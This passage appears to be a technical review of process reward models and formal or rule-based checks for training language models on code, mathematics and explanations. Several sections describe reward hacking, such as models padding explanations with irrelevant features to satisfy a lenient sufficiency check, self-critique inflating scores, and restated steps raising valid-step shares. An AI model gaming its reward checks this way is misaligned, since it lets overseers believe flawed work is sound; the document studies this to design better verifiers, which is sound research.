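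Li and colleagues then trained a PRM to predict these labels. It worked only when its input included the code and test feedback as well as the thoughts. A PRM trained as is usual for mathematics, on thoughts alone and with right-or-wrong labels, chose among candidate solutions no better than random scores did. A likely reason is that a mathematical step often contains a partial result that a reader can check, whereas a step such as "use a greedy algorithm" may be right or wrong for reasons that only appear in the program.

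When a program fails the visible tests, the method uses the PRM to find weak thoughts and has the generating model rewrite them. This procedure outperformed several search methods on APPS and Codeforces problems with both GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite. The closest competitor, RethinkMCTS, also rewrites thoughts but doesn't use a trained PRM to find them.

*FunPRM* (2026), which presents another PRM for code, argues that CodePRM isn't a process reward model in the usual sense, because partial programs produce no execution feedback and so CodePRM can't score them directly. This limitation matters more than the name, because a search has to generate a complete program before it can abandon a bad plan.

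Yu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Through Execution*, accept that cost and dispense with the trained PRM. In their method, Outcome-Refining Process Supervision, each step of the search consists of some reasoning and a complete program. The program runs on unit tests while a profiler records its running time, processor instructions and memory behaviour. Other measurements, such as length and complexity, come from the code itself. A weighted sum of all these gives an execution score ω. The model that wrote the program then reads the results, writes a critique and gives its own score ρ. The step's total is

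$$q = \alpha\rho + \beta\omega, \qquad \alpha + \beta = 1$$

and the search continues from the steps with the highest totals.

The weights determine how long a promising but unfinished idea is kept. Suppose a slow program passes all its tests and gets ω = 0.8, but the critique rates its approach as unpromising, with ρ = 0.3. A better algorithm with a bug in it gets ω = 0.5 and ρ = 0.9. With α = β = 0.5, the better algorithm leads by 0.70 to 0.55. With α = 0.2 and β = 0.8, the slow program leads by 0.70 to 0.58. If α = 0, the score depends only on the measurements, as in outcome supervision. The critique alone sets the score when β = 0, although the model still sees the test results before writing it.

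As long as α is above zero, a more generous critique raises the total score even if the program is unchanged, so the formula doesn't guarantee Yu and colleagues' claim that a model can't raise its score without improving execution. The model may also have written the unit tests, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that such tests don't always assess code well. The danger is smaller here than in training, because the method only guides a search and never updates the model. Across five models and three benchmarks, the paper reports an average improvement of 26.9% in the rate of fully correct programs and a 42.2% reduction in running time. Its comparisons include one-pass reasoning, choosing the best of several samples, and two methods that repair code using test feedback.

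### Sentences turned into queries

The steps of a mathematical solution usually lead to an answer rather than a program, so there may be no code to run. *GroundedPRM* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) instead turns each step into a query for an external tool. The experiments use Wolfram Alpha, an online system that can solve equations. One problem asks for all *x* and *y* with *x* + *y* = 20 and 60*x* − 30*y* = 660. A step substitutes 20 − *x* for *y* and concludes that *x* = 14. The query contains the two original equations, and Wolfram Alpha returns *x* = 14 and *y* = 6, so the step is labeled +1. A step that conflicts with the tool's answer is labeled −1.

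The tool's arithmetic is dependable, but this query solves the whole problem again instead of checking the substitution, so "*x* = 14" would have passed after any derivation, including a false one. Checking only whether 60*x* − 30(20 − *x*) = 660 implies *x* = 14 would have tested the step more directly.

GroundedPRM also mixes each step's label with what happens later. Its search completes the solution from step *i*, checks the later steps and compares the final answer with the known one. The step's value is

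$$Q_i = v_i + \frac{1}{T-1-i}\sum_{j=i+1}^{T-1} d_j v_j + \beta F$$

Here *v*ᵢ is the tool's label for the step itself, *T* is the number of steps, *d*ⱼ is a weight on each later label, and *F* is +1 if the final answer is right and −1 if it is wrong. The PRM is trained on the sign of the combined score. For example, if all the weights are 1, a false step gets −1 from the tool. If every later step passes and the answer is right, the step gains 1 from the average and 1 from the answer, for a total of +1. It would then count as right, as the baker's false subtraction did under Monte Carlo labelling, even though the tool had labelled it false. Zhang and colleagues filter out inconsistent solutions afterwards, which may remove some of these cases.

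GroundedPRM was trained on about 40,000 labelled samples, a tenth of the number used by the best earlier PRM with automatic labels. The paper reports a relative improvement of up to 26% in average score on ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the wrong step in a solution. It also reports that GroundedPRM outperformed PRMs trained on human labels when used to choose each next step during problem solving.

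### Reasoning credited for helping another model

Han, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Is Not Enough*, take the greatest distance between the reasoning and the check. Their method, TraceLift, trains a "planner" to write the reasoning and leaves the program or answer to a separate "executor" whose parameters never change. The executor attempts each problem several times with the planner's reasoning and several times without it. The difference in success rate is the *uplift*:

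$$u = \hat{p}_{\text{with}} - \hat{p}_{\text{without}}$$

If the executor succeeds in 6 of 8 attempts with the reasoning and 2 of 8 without, the uplift is 0.5. The planner's reward is

$$R = 0.5\,V + 0.5\,q\,u$$

where *V* records whether the executor's output passes the task's check, and *q* is a score between 0 and 1 from a learned model of reasoning quality. Han and colleagues trained that model on 6,000 groups of solutions, each with a good piece of reasoning and several copies containing planted errors, such as a wrong operation or a missing edge case. For code, the scoring criteria also penalise reasoning that gives away the finished solution, which would otherwise be an easy way to help the executor.

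With *V* = 1, *q* = 0.8 and an uplift of 0.5, the reward is 0.7. Fluent reasoning that makes no difference gets 0.5, however high its quality score. When reasoning does harm, the product oddly lowers the reward more if the quality score is higher. At an uplift of −0.25, a quality score of 0.9 reduces the reward by about 0.11, but a score of 0.2 reduces it by only 0.025. If the executor already solves a problem every time, no reasoning can produce a positive uplift.

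The comparison is with planners trained only on whether the executor's output passed.

| Planner and executor | Code, pass/fail reward | Code, TraceLift | Mathematics, pass/fail reward | Mathematics, TraceLift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.3 | 54.9 | 64.7 | 69.2 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 32.5 | 34.5 | 22.1 | 23.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.9 | 68.3 | 71.5 | 72.3 |

These are average percentages over four benchmarks in each subject. The gains in code range from 2.0 to 2.6 points. Much of the largest gain in mathematics comes from one benchmark, SVAMP, where Qwen2.5-7B rose from 68.7% to 89.7%. On the other three, it gained between 2 and 4 points. The table doesn't separate the effects of the uplift and the learned quality score, because the pass/fail planners had neither. The executor comes from the same model family as the planner, so it is unclear whether the reasoning would help an executor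 from another family as much.

### Sound plans that fail and wrong plans that pass

A plan judged by testing the program written from it can fail because of mistakes in the code, or pass despite mistakes of its own. For example, the first-reading plan for finding the highest temperature takes the first reading as the highest so far and replaces it whenever a later one is higher. This plan is sound, but the model might write `<` where it needs `>`. The zero plan starts from 0 and so has the same bug as the earlier temperature program, but the model codes it exactly as described.

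| Readings | Correct answer | First-reading plan, badly coded | Zero plan, coded as described |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 8, 5 | 8 | 3 | 8 |
| 12, 7 | 12 | 7 | 12 |
| −3, −8, −5 | −3 | −8 | 0 |

If the tests include only the first two rows, the sound plan gets a score of 0 and the wrong plan gets full marks. Training on these labels would teach a model to start from 0.

Writing more programs from each plan reduces the effect of the coding slip on the plan's label. Suppose that six of eight programs written from the first-reading plan are correct and two contain the slip. The average pass rate rises to 0.75, which is a fairer label. But all eight programs from the zero plan still pass, so the wrong plan still scores higher, at 1, and writing more programs wouldn't change that. Only the test with negative readings corrects the ranking, by lowering the zero plan's score to 2/3, below the sound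 plan's.

Uplift has the same weakness, because it uses the same tests to measure success. It also depends on the executor, since a sound plan that one executor codes correctly may be too difficult for another and so get a lower label. Both Nechnech and colleagues and Ye and colleagues largely avoid faulty surrounding code by placing each new piece in a program known to work. A prose plan can't be tested this way unless a correct program that follows it already exists.

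### Errors that raise no exception

In data analysis, an agent (a model that acts repeatedly and sees the result of each action) loads a file, cleans it, and fits a statistical model or draws a chart. There is often no test to run after each step, so the most obvious signal is whether the code crashed. Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding the Scientific Process*, show that this signal is misleading, because good steps can crash and bad steps can run without error.

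A *silent error* gives a wrong result without raising an exception, the message Python gives when it can't continue. In one of the paper's cases, an agent mapping the effect of proposed roads on deforestation has to mark a 5.5 km risk zone. The code runs and prints that it saved the picture, but the picture doesn't show the zone. An existing PRM marked the step correct.

The opposite mistake is to give low scores to useful exploratory steps, which general PRMs do even in attempts that end with the right answer. In another case, an agent opens an unfamiliar file, guesses that it has a column called "dataset" and gets an exception because it doesn't. The agent has still learned something about the file and can correct itself at the next step. An agent trained on low scores for such steps might learn not to look at the data before using it.

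Qiu and colleagues tested three PRMs built for general reasoning on part of DABStep, a data analysis benchmark, by having them choose among several attempts. One of them, ThinkPRM, raised accuracy from 32.7% for a single attempt to 40.0% when choosing among 16. None of the three did better than taking the most common answer.

The paper's own model, DataPRM, writes and runs code to inspect the agent's files and variables before it scores a step. In the deforestation case, it could open the picture or examine the shapes that the code was supposed to draw. It can give three verdicts, so a correctable exploratory error need not count as either a correct step or a fatal one. DataPRM has four billion parameters and was trained on just over 7,000 examples. When used to choose among the agents' attempts, it improved their results by 7.21% on ScienceAgentBench and 11.28% on DABStep. Agents trained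 by reinforcement learning with DataPRM as a reward scored 78.73% on DABench and 64.84% on TableBench, higher than agents trained on outcomes alone. Running code gives DataPRM better evidence, but the verdict is still a model's judgment, and DataPRM may look in the wrong place or misinterpret what it finds.

The inspection can also be slow. When DataPRM scores a finished attempt, it first reruns all the agent's earlier code to recreate the files and variables as they were before the step. *AdaPRA* (2026), which uses DataPRM as a baseline for supervising agents while they work, found this infeasible because a single attempt could spend hours training models. Its adapted version avoids the rerun by giving DataPRM access to the agent's current files. However, DataPRM may check several steps at once, and by then a later step may have overwritten the file that an earlier one produced.

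## Steps checked by solvers, proof assistants and fixed rules

A solver can test a deductive step directly, without a program built around it. The step is valid if no possible case makes every premise true and the conclusion false. The solver therefore searches for a case that satisfies both the premises and the negation of the conclusion. If it finds one, the step is invalid and that case is a counterexample. If no such case exists, the step is valid.

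Suppose a problem gives three facts about a shop: if the alarm is on, the door is locked; if the door is locked, the lights are off; and the alarm is on. A model has to show that the lights are off, and writes:

1. The alarm is on, and if the alarm is on, the door is locked. So the door is locked.
2. The door is locked, and if the alarm is on, the door is locked. So the lights are off.

A stands for "the alarm is on", B for "the door is locked" and C for "the lights are off". "If A then B" is false only when A is true and B is false, so the solver treats it as "not A, or B".

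| Step | What must all be true | Search by hand | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A; not A, or B; not B | A must be true and B false, which breaks the middle formula | No case, accept |
| 2 | B; not A, or B; not C | A true, B true, C false satisfies all three | Counterexample, reject |

The conclusion of step 2 is true in this problem, but the step fails because it cites the rule about the alarm instead of the rule about the lights. Comparing "the lights are off" with an answer key would not have exposed the error.

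The method has two loopholes. First, a model could assume whatever it needed, so another check has to confirm that every premise comes from the problem or an earlier step. Second, the premises could contradict each other. If an earlier step had wrongly concluded that the door is *not* locked, a later step could cite that result together with the alarm and its rule. No case satisfies all three premises, so the solver would accept any conclusion.

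### Training a scorer on solver verdicts

*Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses such verdicts to train a PRM. In its method, FoVer, a language model solves problems in formal notation, resampling until the output has the required format, and a formal tool then labels each step. For logic problems, the tool is Z3, a solver for logical formulas and arithmetic. For school math word problems, it is Isabelle, a *proof assistant*, or program that checks a formal proof command by command. Each word problem's conditions become premises, a proposed answer becomes the statement to prove, and the model writes the proof.

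FoVer labels each step independently, so a step that follows correctly from an earlier mistake is still labelled correct. Its dataset, FoVer-40K, has 20,000 logic steps and 20,000 proof steps, half of them wrong. The method needs only one model call per solution, to write the solution itself, whereas Monte Carlo labelling typically needs eight calls per step.

Kamoi and colleagues trained two small open models to label each step "correct" or "incorrect", and tested them on problems in ordinary English. Each PRM chose among seven solutions, rating each by its lowest-scoring step. The baseline is the same model choosing without this training. The table shows the percentage of chosen solutions that were right.

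| Problems in English | Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | With FoVer | Qwen 2.5 7B, untrained | With FoVer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 48.9 | 50.6 | 54.2 | 56.6 |
| Mathematics | 53.0 | 54.7 | 64.8 | 66.2 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 47.8 | 55.6 | 58.4 | 58.4 |
| General knowledge, without mathematics | 56.8 | 54.8 | 58.0 | 60.4 |
| Schedules, tracking objects, sorting words | 74.0 | 80.0 | 69.7 | 70.7 |

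The gains are modest in logic and mathematics, the subjects closest to the training data. They are clearer when the PRM has to find the wrong steps itself. On ProcessBench, the chance that a correct step scores higher than a wrong one rose from 67.4% to 77.3% for Llama and from 75.9% to 85.8% for Qwen.

On the last three rows, Kamoi and colleagues also compared FoVer with five existing PRMs, trained on human or Monte Carlo labels. The Llama version of FoVer beat both of the PRMs it was compared with on two rows and did worse than both on general knowledge. The three existing PRMs built on Qwen did worse than the untrained model on two of the rows, so the Qwen version of FoVer beat them there while doing little or no better than the untrained model. All five existing PRMs had learned from mathematics or code, so the comparison tests how well PRMs carry over to unfamiliar subjects, not whether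 solver labels are better than human ones for mathematics. The comparison with the untrained model also doesn't separate the benefit of accurate labels from the benefit of practice at labelling steps. Training the same model on the same solutions with Monte Carlo labels would separate the two.

The training may also make a PRM too strict. One problem asks for a whole number *x* with 3/5 < *x*/7 < 7/9. One solution step rounds the upper limit on *x*, 5.444…, to 5.44, which is harmless because *x* is 5 either way. The untrained Llama model scored the step 1.00, and the FoVer version scored it 0.68.

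### A bound that does not explain the transfer

Why should labels on formal proofs help with English at all? Rahman and Alsharari (2026), in *VeriBound*, offer a theorem about it. In simplified form, it says that with high probability

$$\text{error on new tasks} \;\le\; \text{error on training labels} + \Delta + D(1+2L) + \text{terms that shrink with more data}$$

Here Δ is the share of labels that the formal tool gets wrong. *D* measures how different the new steps are from the training steps. It is the largest difference, over all possible categories of step, in how often a category occurs in the two sets. *L* is how sharply the PRM's score can change when a step changes slightly. The remaining terms depend on how flexible the PRM is and how far training has moved it from its starting point.

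The theorem assumes that the training steps are drawn independently, although steps from the same solution are related. It also assumes that similar steps get similar labels, which is a poor fit for logic, where citing the wrong rule was enough to make step 2 invalid. The proof implicitly assumes that a given step should get the same label in both settings. This may not hold for the rounded 5.44, because rounding that is acceptable in an informal solution is invalid in a formal proof.

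The larger problem is that *D* is close to 1, because nearly all of FoVer's training steps are in formal notation and almost all of its test steps are in English. The upper bound on the error rate is then about 1, which is true of any error rate. The theorem is compatible with the transfer that Kamoi and colleagues observed but does not explain it.

The paper's experiments don't support the theorem. The paper lists a bound of 0.252 for *D* = 0.30, but the *D* term alone adds at least 0.30, so the stated formula cannot have produced that figure.

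### Fixed rules

Some steps have such a regular form that a short program can check them without a solver. For example, a program can check that a call to an outside tool names a tool that exists and supplies the right kinds of input. It can also check that a work plan includes every task once and puts each task after the ones it depends on. Rahman and Alsharari mention one such approach, the verifiable process reward models that Pronesti, Belz and Hou proposed in 2026 for structured reasoning.

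*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Bhat, 2026) uses rules like these throughout a program built from ten kinds of small component. Four kinds are ordinary code, and six combine code with a small fine-tuned language model. Each component has a *typed contract*, which specifies its input and output types and the conditions its output must meet. For example, one component expands terms in a text using a fixed dictionary. A language model chooses which terms to expand, and code checks that the original words all remain in order and that every insertion is a dictionary entry.

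Bhat argues that PRMs undo part of what RLVR achieved. RLVR removed the learned judge from the reward, and a PRM puts one back at every step, along with its "gameability". A contract instead extends the program check to the steps.

This holds only for what a contract can express. In the component that orders tasks, for example, code checks that the order respects the listed dependencies, but a language model lists them. If the model doesn't list that bread must be baked before it is packed, the order "mix, pack, bake" passes the check. Bhat acknowledges this limit and distinguishes contracts that guarantee a property from those that only catch some violations. He says that "verification" in the paper does not mean formal correctness.

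The experiments don't test the argument either. On a coding benchmark and a customer-service benchmark, the system scores on average 27.8 points higher than three published models trained by reinforcement learning. But Bhat doesn't run a version without contracts, and no model trains against them by reinforcement learning, so there is little opportunity to game them. The source of the coding gains is also unclear. The system scores between 77.5% and 85.0% on the coding benchmark whichever main model it uses, although those models score between 28.7% and 67.9% alone. In the one selected program that the paper prints, a fine-tuned 27-billion-parameter component writes the code, so much of the skill may come from that component.

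In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) provide better evidence on gaming. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics twice, once with a program that checks final answers and once with the product of a PRM's step scores. Accuracy on GSM8K was 71.1% with the program and 31.2% with the PRM. With the PRM, a 7-billion-parameter model lost at most about three points on any of six benchmarks.

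VeriGate itself keeps the learned scorer but restricts when it can act. If some of a model's attempts at a problem are right and some wrong, only the answer check counts. If all are wrong, the answer check gives the model nothing to learn from, and the PRM takes over. This is common: before training, the two models failed every attempt on 46% and 42% of the problems in MATH. The credit for step *j* of attempt *i* is then the sum of the PRM's scores *r* from that step to the last step, *S*ᵢ:

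$$c_{i,j} = \sum_{k=j}^{S_i} r_{i,k}$$

The method subtracts the average of all these sums for the problem from each sum, then divides by their standard deviation. Agrawal and colleagues prove that adding the same amount to every sum, or multiplying every sum by the same positive number, does not change the result. They conclude that this rules out a common kind of reward hacking, in which a model adopts a style that raises all its scores.

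But a style that adds the same amount to every step score doesn't add the same amount to every sum, because the sums for earlier steps include more scores. The sums also favour long solutions. Suppose two attempts fail, one with two steps and one with four, and the PRM gives all six steps 0.8. The sums are 1.6 and 0.8 for the short attempt and 3.2, 2.4, 1.6 and 0.8 for the long one, with an average of 1.73. Only the first two steps of the long attempt are above average, so training encourages those two and discourages the other four.

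VeriGate was harder to game than the plain PRM reward. On a set of hard problems, the model trained on PRM scores alone received 0.51 from the PRM used in its training and 0.03 from a different one, while VeriGate's model received 0.20 and 0.14. However, neither model got more than 2% of the answers right. The paper's headline improvements of about 20% and 12% over ordinary training are averages of relative gains. In percentage points, the average gains are 3.0 for the smaller model and 1.6 for the larger, and about two-thirds of the smaller model's gain comes from one benchmark.

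### Translating prose into formal language

Most reasoning is neither a formula nor a tool call, so a model has to translate it before a formal tool can check it. Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe*, do this one step at a time. GPT-4o rewrites each step of a mathematical solution as a statement in Lean, a widely used proof assistant. What held before the step becomes the premise, and what the step claims becomes the goal. A second model tries to prove the statement, and Lean checks the proof. There are four possible results:

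- the step needs no check, for instance because it only repeats the question;
- the translation fails, as it often may in geometry and combinatorics, which are hard to express in Lean;
- the translation succeeds and the prover finds a proof;
- the translation succeeds but the prover finds no proof.

None of these four results shows that the step is false. The solver in the shop example either showed that no counterexample exists or produced one, but a failed proof attempt may mean that the step is wrong, the translation is wrong, or the prover stopped too soon. Safe therefore doesn't reject a step on this evidence. A small neural network converts the sequence of results into one score for the solution, which Safe combines with the score from an ordinary PRM. Liu and colleagues report that combining the scores improves the choice among five solutions.

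They also report that the prover succeeds on over 80% of the translated statements within a limited number of attempts. This success rate measures the prover's performance, not the accuracy of the translations, which Lean checks only for correct form.

A small translation error can make a correct step unprovable or an incorrect step provable. In Lean, subtraction on the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. The step "if 3 − *x* = 0, then *x* = 3" is correct in ordinary arithmetic. If the translator declares *x* a natural number, the statement becomes false because *x* = 5 also gives 0, so no prover can prove it. The incorrect step "3 − 5 = 0" becomes provable if the translator treats its numbers as natural numbers.

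In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) try to keep the English and Lean versions of a proof consistent by having one model write both. Claude models receive a theorem and write a proof that pairs each English sentence with the Lean command that carries it out. They get no feedback from Lean, so the proofs contain the mistakes the models naturally make. Lean then checks the commands in order. Steps before the first failure are labelled correct, and the failing step and all later ones incorrect. A second model call tries once to repair purely syntactic failures and discards proofs where the English and the Lean disagree. About 17,800 theorems produced 13,940 labelled proofs, and further filtering left 10,634, with 152,005 steps.

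Before the last round of filtering, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had another model, Claude Opus 5, check 99 of the proofs without seeing their labels. It disputed one of the 52 proofs labelled correct and found no error in 20 of the 47 labelled incorrect. Many of these 20 had been rejected for formal reasons, such as an automatic Lean command that could not finish a sound argument. The team removed all the failures it had classified as formal, but some formal failures had been classified as mathematical errors and remain. In each of the two largest categories of mathematical error, which together account for about half of the remaining failures, Opus 5 judged 13 of 30 rejected steps sound. The team attributes most of these to correct steps whose Lean version failed for formal reasons. The judge is itself a model, but its findings fit the method, since Lean's acceptance of a proof is strong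 evidence that the English version is correct, while a rejection is much weaker evidence that it is wrong.

The labels were still useful for training. The team used them to train a 4-billion-parameter model to read English proofs and label their steps, and trained an identical model for the same number of updates on PRM800K, the human-labelled dataset. Each benchmark has its own measure of accuracy, in percent.

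| Benchmark | Untrained | PRM800K labels | Lean labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeanPRM-Bench | 48.2 | 60.3 | 74.7 |
| Hard2Verify | 37.1 | 63.1 | 72.8 |
| IMO-GradingBench | 53.8 | 57.0 | 66.4 |
| PRMBench | 42.5 | 43.3 | 47.4 |
| ProcessBench | 74.3 | 83.0 | 74.9 |

This is a stronger control than FoVer's, since both models learned to label steps in the same way. But the training sets differ in their problems as well as their labels. PRM800K consists of solutions with a final answer, while LeanPRM consists of proofs. ProcessBench, the only benchmark where the model trained on PRM800K wins, also consists of solutions with a final answer. The largest gain from training on LeanPRM is on LeanPRM-Bench, whose labels come from the same process as the training labels and may share their errors. Four much larger commercial models all disagreed with the benchmark's labels on the same 26 of its 200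 proofs. Those proofs may be hard, or their labels may be wrong.

Long solutions make translation errors harder to avoid. If each step has a 90% chance of a faithful translation and the errors are independent, the chance that all ten steps of a solution are faithful is

$$0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$$

The proofs in LeanPRM average about 14 steps, which lowers the figure to 23%. Each step would need a success rate of about 99.3% for nine out of ten 14-step proofs to be faithful throughout. Real errors are probably not independent. A translator that declares *x* a natural number in the first step is likely to repeat the mistake in the remaining steps, so the errors are concentrated in fewer solutions and more solutions have none.

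The labelling rule determines how many steps one bad translation can mislabel. Suppose all 14 steps of a proof are sound, but Lean rejects the fourth because it was translated badly. LeanPRM's rule would mislabel steps 4 to 14, while judging each step independently, as in FoVer, would mislabel only the fourth.

### Valid steps and useful steps

Even with a perfect translation, a solver can accept a valid step that doesn't help the proof. In the shop problem, "the alarm is on or the lights are off" follows from the fact that the alarm is on, but it brings the proof no closer to a conclusion about the lights. A model can produce any number of such steps by restating what it already has. If the reward were the share of valid steps, adding four restated premises to a solution with two valid steps out of four would raise its score from 0.5 to 0.75.

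Proof assistants catch some irrelevant steps. Lean applies each command to the current list of known facts and remaining goals, and a command that doesn't fit them fails. *Expected Value Alignment for Generative Reward Modeling in Formal Mathematics Verification* (2026) gives the example of a step that is true in isolation but refers to objects the proof has not introduced. But Lean accepts irrelevant steps that are valid, such as a proof that 2 + 2 = 4 within an argument about triangles, as long as the rest of the proof is complete.

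Liu and colleagues call a formal check *retrospective* because it tests whether a step follows from what came before. They call a PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels *prospective* because it predicts whether the solution will reach the right answer from that step. The baker's false subtraction does badly on the formal check but fairly well with the PRM, since most continuations repaired it. The idle remark about the alarm passes the formal check and probably makes little difference to the PRM's prediction. Because of this difference, Safe combines the two scores, although the prospective score again comes from a learned model.

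A computer can test whether a step in a finished formal proof is useful by deleting it and checking whether the rest of the proof is still valid. The test doesn't work on failed attempts, because they contain no complete proof. A step that is unnecessary in one proof may also be essential in another, so the test measures what a step contributed to a particular proof rather than whether it was worth trying.

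## What training does with an inexact check

A check that is wrong about one output in ten will mislabel about a tenth of a fixed collection, but training changes the outputs the model produces. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring outputs more common, including those the check scores highly by mistake, so a rare mistake can eventually affect most of what the model writes. Mistakes can also become rarer if they penalise a habit that the model can drop. To tell which is happening, researchers need to compare the check with an exact one, which they don't have for most tasks.

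A check can also be exact for one purpose and inexact for another. A check gives a *false positive* when it accepts something wrong and a *false negative* when it rejects something right. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in RLVR, notes that a right answer reached through flawed steps is a false positive if the aim is valid reasoning. A rule that compares the baker's 15 with the answer key is therefore exact for judging the answer, but it can accept flawed working.

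### An exact score for reasons

In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) chose a task in which a model's reasons can be checked exactly. The model has to explain decisions made by access rules, such as whether an AI agent may send a particular email. Each request has ten features, including the tool, the user's role, the destination and whether the message contains passwords. An ordered list of rules allows or blocks the request. The features have only 124,416 possible combinations, so a computer can work out the decision for every one.

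Suppose the rules block an intern's request to send passwords to a public website. To test whether the role, the passwords and the destination explain the decision, the computer keeps those three features fixed and tries every combination of the other seven. If the answer is always "block", the three features are *sufficient*. If they are sufficient together, but leaving out any one would allow a different answer, they are a *minimal sufficient reason*.

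The model receives the request, the rules and the decision, and writes two to four sentences of explanation. A program picks out the features that the explanation mentions. *Precision* is the share of those features that belong to a minimal sufficient reason. *Recall* is the share of a minimal sufficient reason that the explanation mentions. (If a decision has several such reasons, precision counts features from any of them, and recall uses the one that the explanation covers best.) The exact reward combines precision *P* and recall *R*:

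$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

It then subtracts penalties for an overlong explanation and for stating the wrong decision.

An explanation that lists only the three deciding features has precision and recall of 1 and scores 1.0. If it lists those three and five others, recall is still 1 but precision drops to 3/8, and the score is about 0.55. A *sufficiency check* tests only whether fixing the named features settles the decision. Fixing all eight settles it just as well as fixing the three, so both explanations get full marks. An explanation that lists all ten features would get full marks for any request.

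| Features named | Exact reward | Sufficiency check |
|---|---|---|
| The three that decide the case | 1.00 | 1 |
| Two of the three | 0.80 | below 1 |
| Eight, including the three | 0.55 | 1 |

The second explanation is incomplete, but the exact reward ranks it above the padded third one. The sufficiency check reverses that order because the second explanation's two features don't determine the decision. A check's *selection error* is the probability that it prefers the worse of two outputs, counting ties as one half. In this table, the sufficiency check orders the first two explanations correctly, ties the first and third, and reverses the second and third, so its selection error is (0 + 0.5 + 1)/3 = 0.5. An *optimistic check* scores outputs above their true quality on average.

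### Ten checks, one starting model

Arunkumar and colleagues trained copies of Qwen3-4B, an open model with four billion parameters, against the exact reward and nine weakened versions of it. At each of a run's 150 steps, the model wrote eight explanations of one decision, and training compared their scores. Only the check chosen for a run affected its training, but the exact reward also scored every explanation. Afterwards, each model explained 96 decisions from four sets of rules it hadn't seen in training. Before training, Qwen3-4B scored 0.731 on these decisions.

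In the table, "no signal" means that all eight explanations got the same score. Two numbers in a cell come from two separate runs.

| Check used in training | Its defect | Selection error | Steps with no signal | Final true score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact reward | None | 0 | 11, 24 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Sufficiency | Ignores irrelevant features | 0.209 | 68, 51 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall only | Ignores irrelevant features | 0.193 | 75 | 0.692 |
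| Outcome only | Looks only at the stated decision | 0.453 | 137 | 0.714 |
| 5% noise | Misreads each feature 5% of the time | 0.080 | 0 | 0.821 |
| 15% noise | Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.192 | 0 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| 30% noise | Misreads each feature 30% of the time | 0.351 | 0 | 0.641 |
| Outdated rules | Lacks one of the access rules | 0.066 | 16, 4 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Merged features | Can't tell some similar features apart | 0.036 | 9, 12 | 0.844, 0.806 |
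| Model judge | A language model lists the features mentioned | 0.090 | 26 | 0.865 |

Training with the exact reward raised the true score to 0.871 on average. Training with the sufficiency check lowered it below the starting score in both runs, even though the first run's model scored 0.940 on the check. This is reward hacking, because the models had learned to pad their explanations with extra features. The average number of features named rose during training from 6.0 to 7.5 in one run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the other. The explanations became slightly shorter in words, so a developer watching for growing length would have missed the change. Training with the recall-only check had the same effect, producing a model that scored 0.974 on the check when its true score was 0.692.

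The outcome-only check gave no signal in 137 of 150 steps. The prompt contained the decision and the model repeated it correctly, so all eight explanations usually got full marks, whatever reasons they gave. The final score of 0.714 is within the margin of error of the starting score.

Noise was more harmful than its percentages suggest. If the check misreads each of ten features 15% of the time, the chance that it misreads at least one is

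$$1 - 0.85^{10} \approx 0.80$$

so about four explanations in five get a score based on the wrong features. The final scores at 15% noise, 0.678 and 0.648, are nearly as low as those from the sufficiency check. The difference is that the noisy check gave its models low scores too, so a developer would have known that something was wrong. Noise also did far more damage when the training procedure itself was unstable. In an earlier version without gradient clipping, which limits how far one step can change the model, the 15% run collapsed to 0.083 on a small test.

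Outdated rules and merged features did little or no harm because they mostly preserved the ranking of explanations. Lowering every explanation's score by the same amount wouldn't change the advantages.

The model judge was just as harmless, but its task was narrow. Claude Haiku, a small commercial model, listed the features that each explanation mentioned, and a program calculated the score from the exact reasons. A judge that rated the whole explanation could be wrong in many more ways. The result also comes from a single run.

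### How much damage to expect

Arunkumar and colleagues summarise the runs in one formula. *Damage* is the average final score under the exact reward minus the final score under the weakened check. If *s* is the selection error and *u* the share of steps that gave a signal, then

$$\text{damage} \approx \beta\, s\, u$$

with β = 1.81 for optimistic checks and 0.77 for pessimistic ones, which score outputs too low on average. They conclude that an optimistic check does 2.3 times as much damage for the same amount of misranking that reaches the model.

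That ratio depends heavily on *u*. The sufficiency check and 15% noise have almost the same selection error and did almost the same damage (0.204 and 0.232 for sufficiency, 0.193 and 0.223 for noise). Sufficiency gets a larger β because only 55% to 66% of its steps gave a signal. Fitting the published values on selection error alone gives 0.60 for optimistic checks and 0.76 for pessimistic ones, which reverses the order. Leaving out the outcome-only run, which barely trained, changes the 0.60 to 1.01.

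The replication provides stronger evidence for the asymmetry. Arunkumar and colleagues rewrote the training program in another software framework and varied the model, the preparatory training, the number of trained parameters and the numerical precision. The sufficiency check did damage in all ten runs, by more than two standard errors in seven of them. In one pair of matched set-ups, the damage was 0.083 and 0.093, compared with 0.018 and 0.012 from 15% noise. The damage from the recall-only check was 0.122. Outdated rules and merged features were again close to harmless.

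The damage was smaller in the ten new runs, where it ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, than in the original two, where it averaged 0.218. Neither the number of trained parameters nor numerical precision explained the difference. In one comparison, the damage was greater when the model started with more skill. With longer preparatory training, Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, reached 0.764 instead of 0.672 under the exact reward, and the damage from the sufficiency check rose from 0.017 to 0.087. A weak model may be unable to exploit the check. All the models had about four billion parameters or fewer, so the experiments don't show whether stronger models would exploit it more.

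Selection error is still useful because a developer can measure it before training. The developer prepares outputs of known quality, some good, some incomplete and some padded, and counts how often the check ranks a pair wrongly. In other subjects, experts or a check that takes more resources to run would have to judge the quality of the outputs, which limits the size of the set. The result also depends on what the set contains. If it had no padded explanations, the sufficiency check would look much better than it is.

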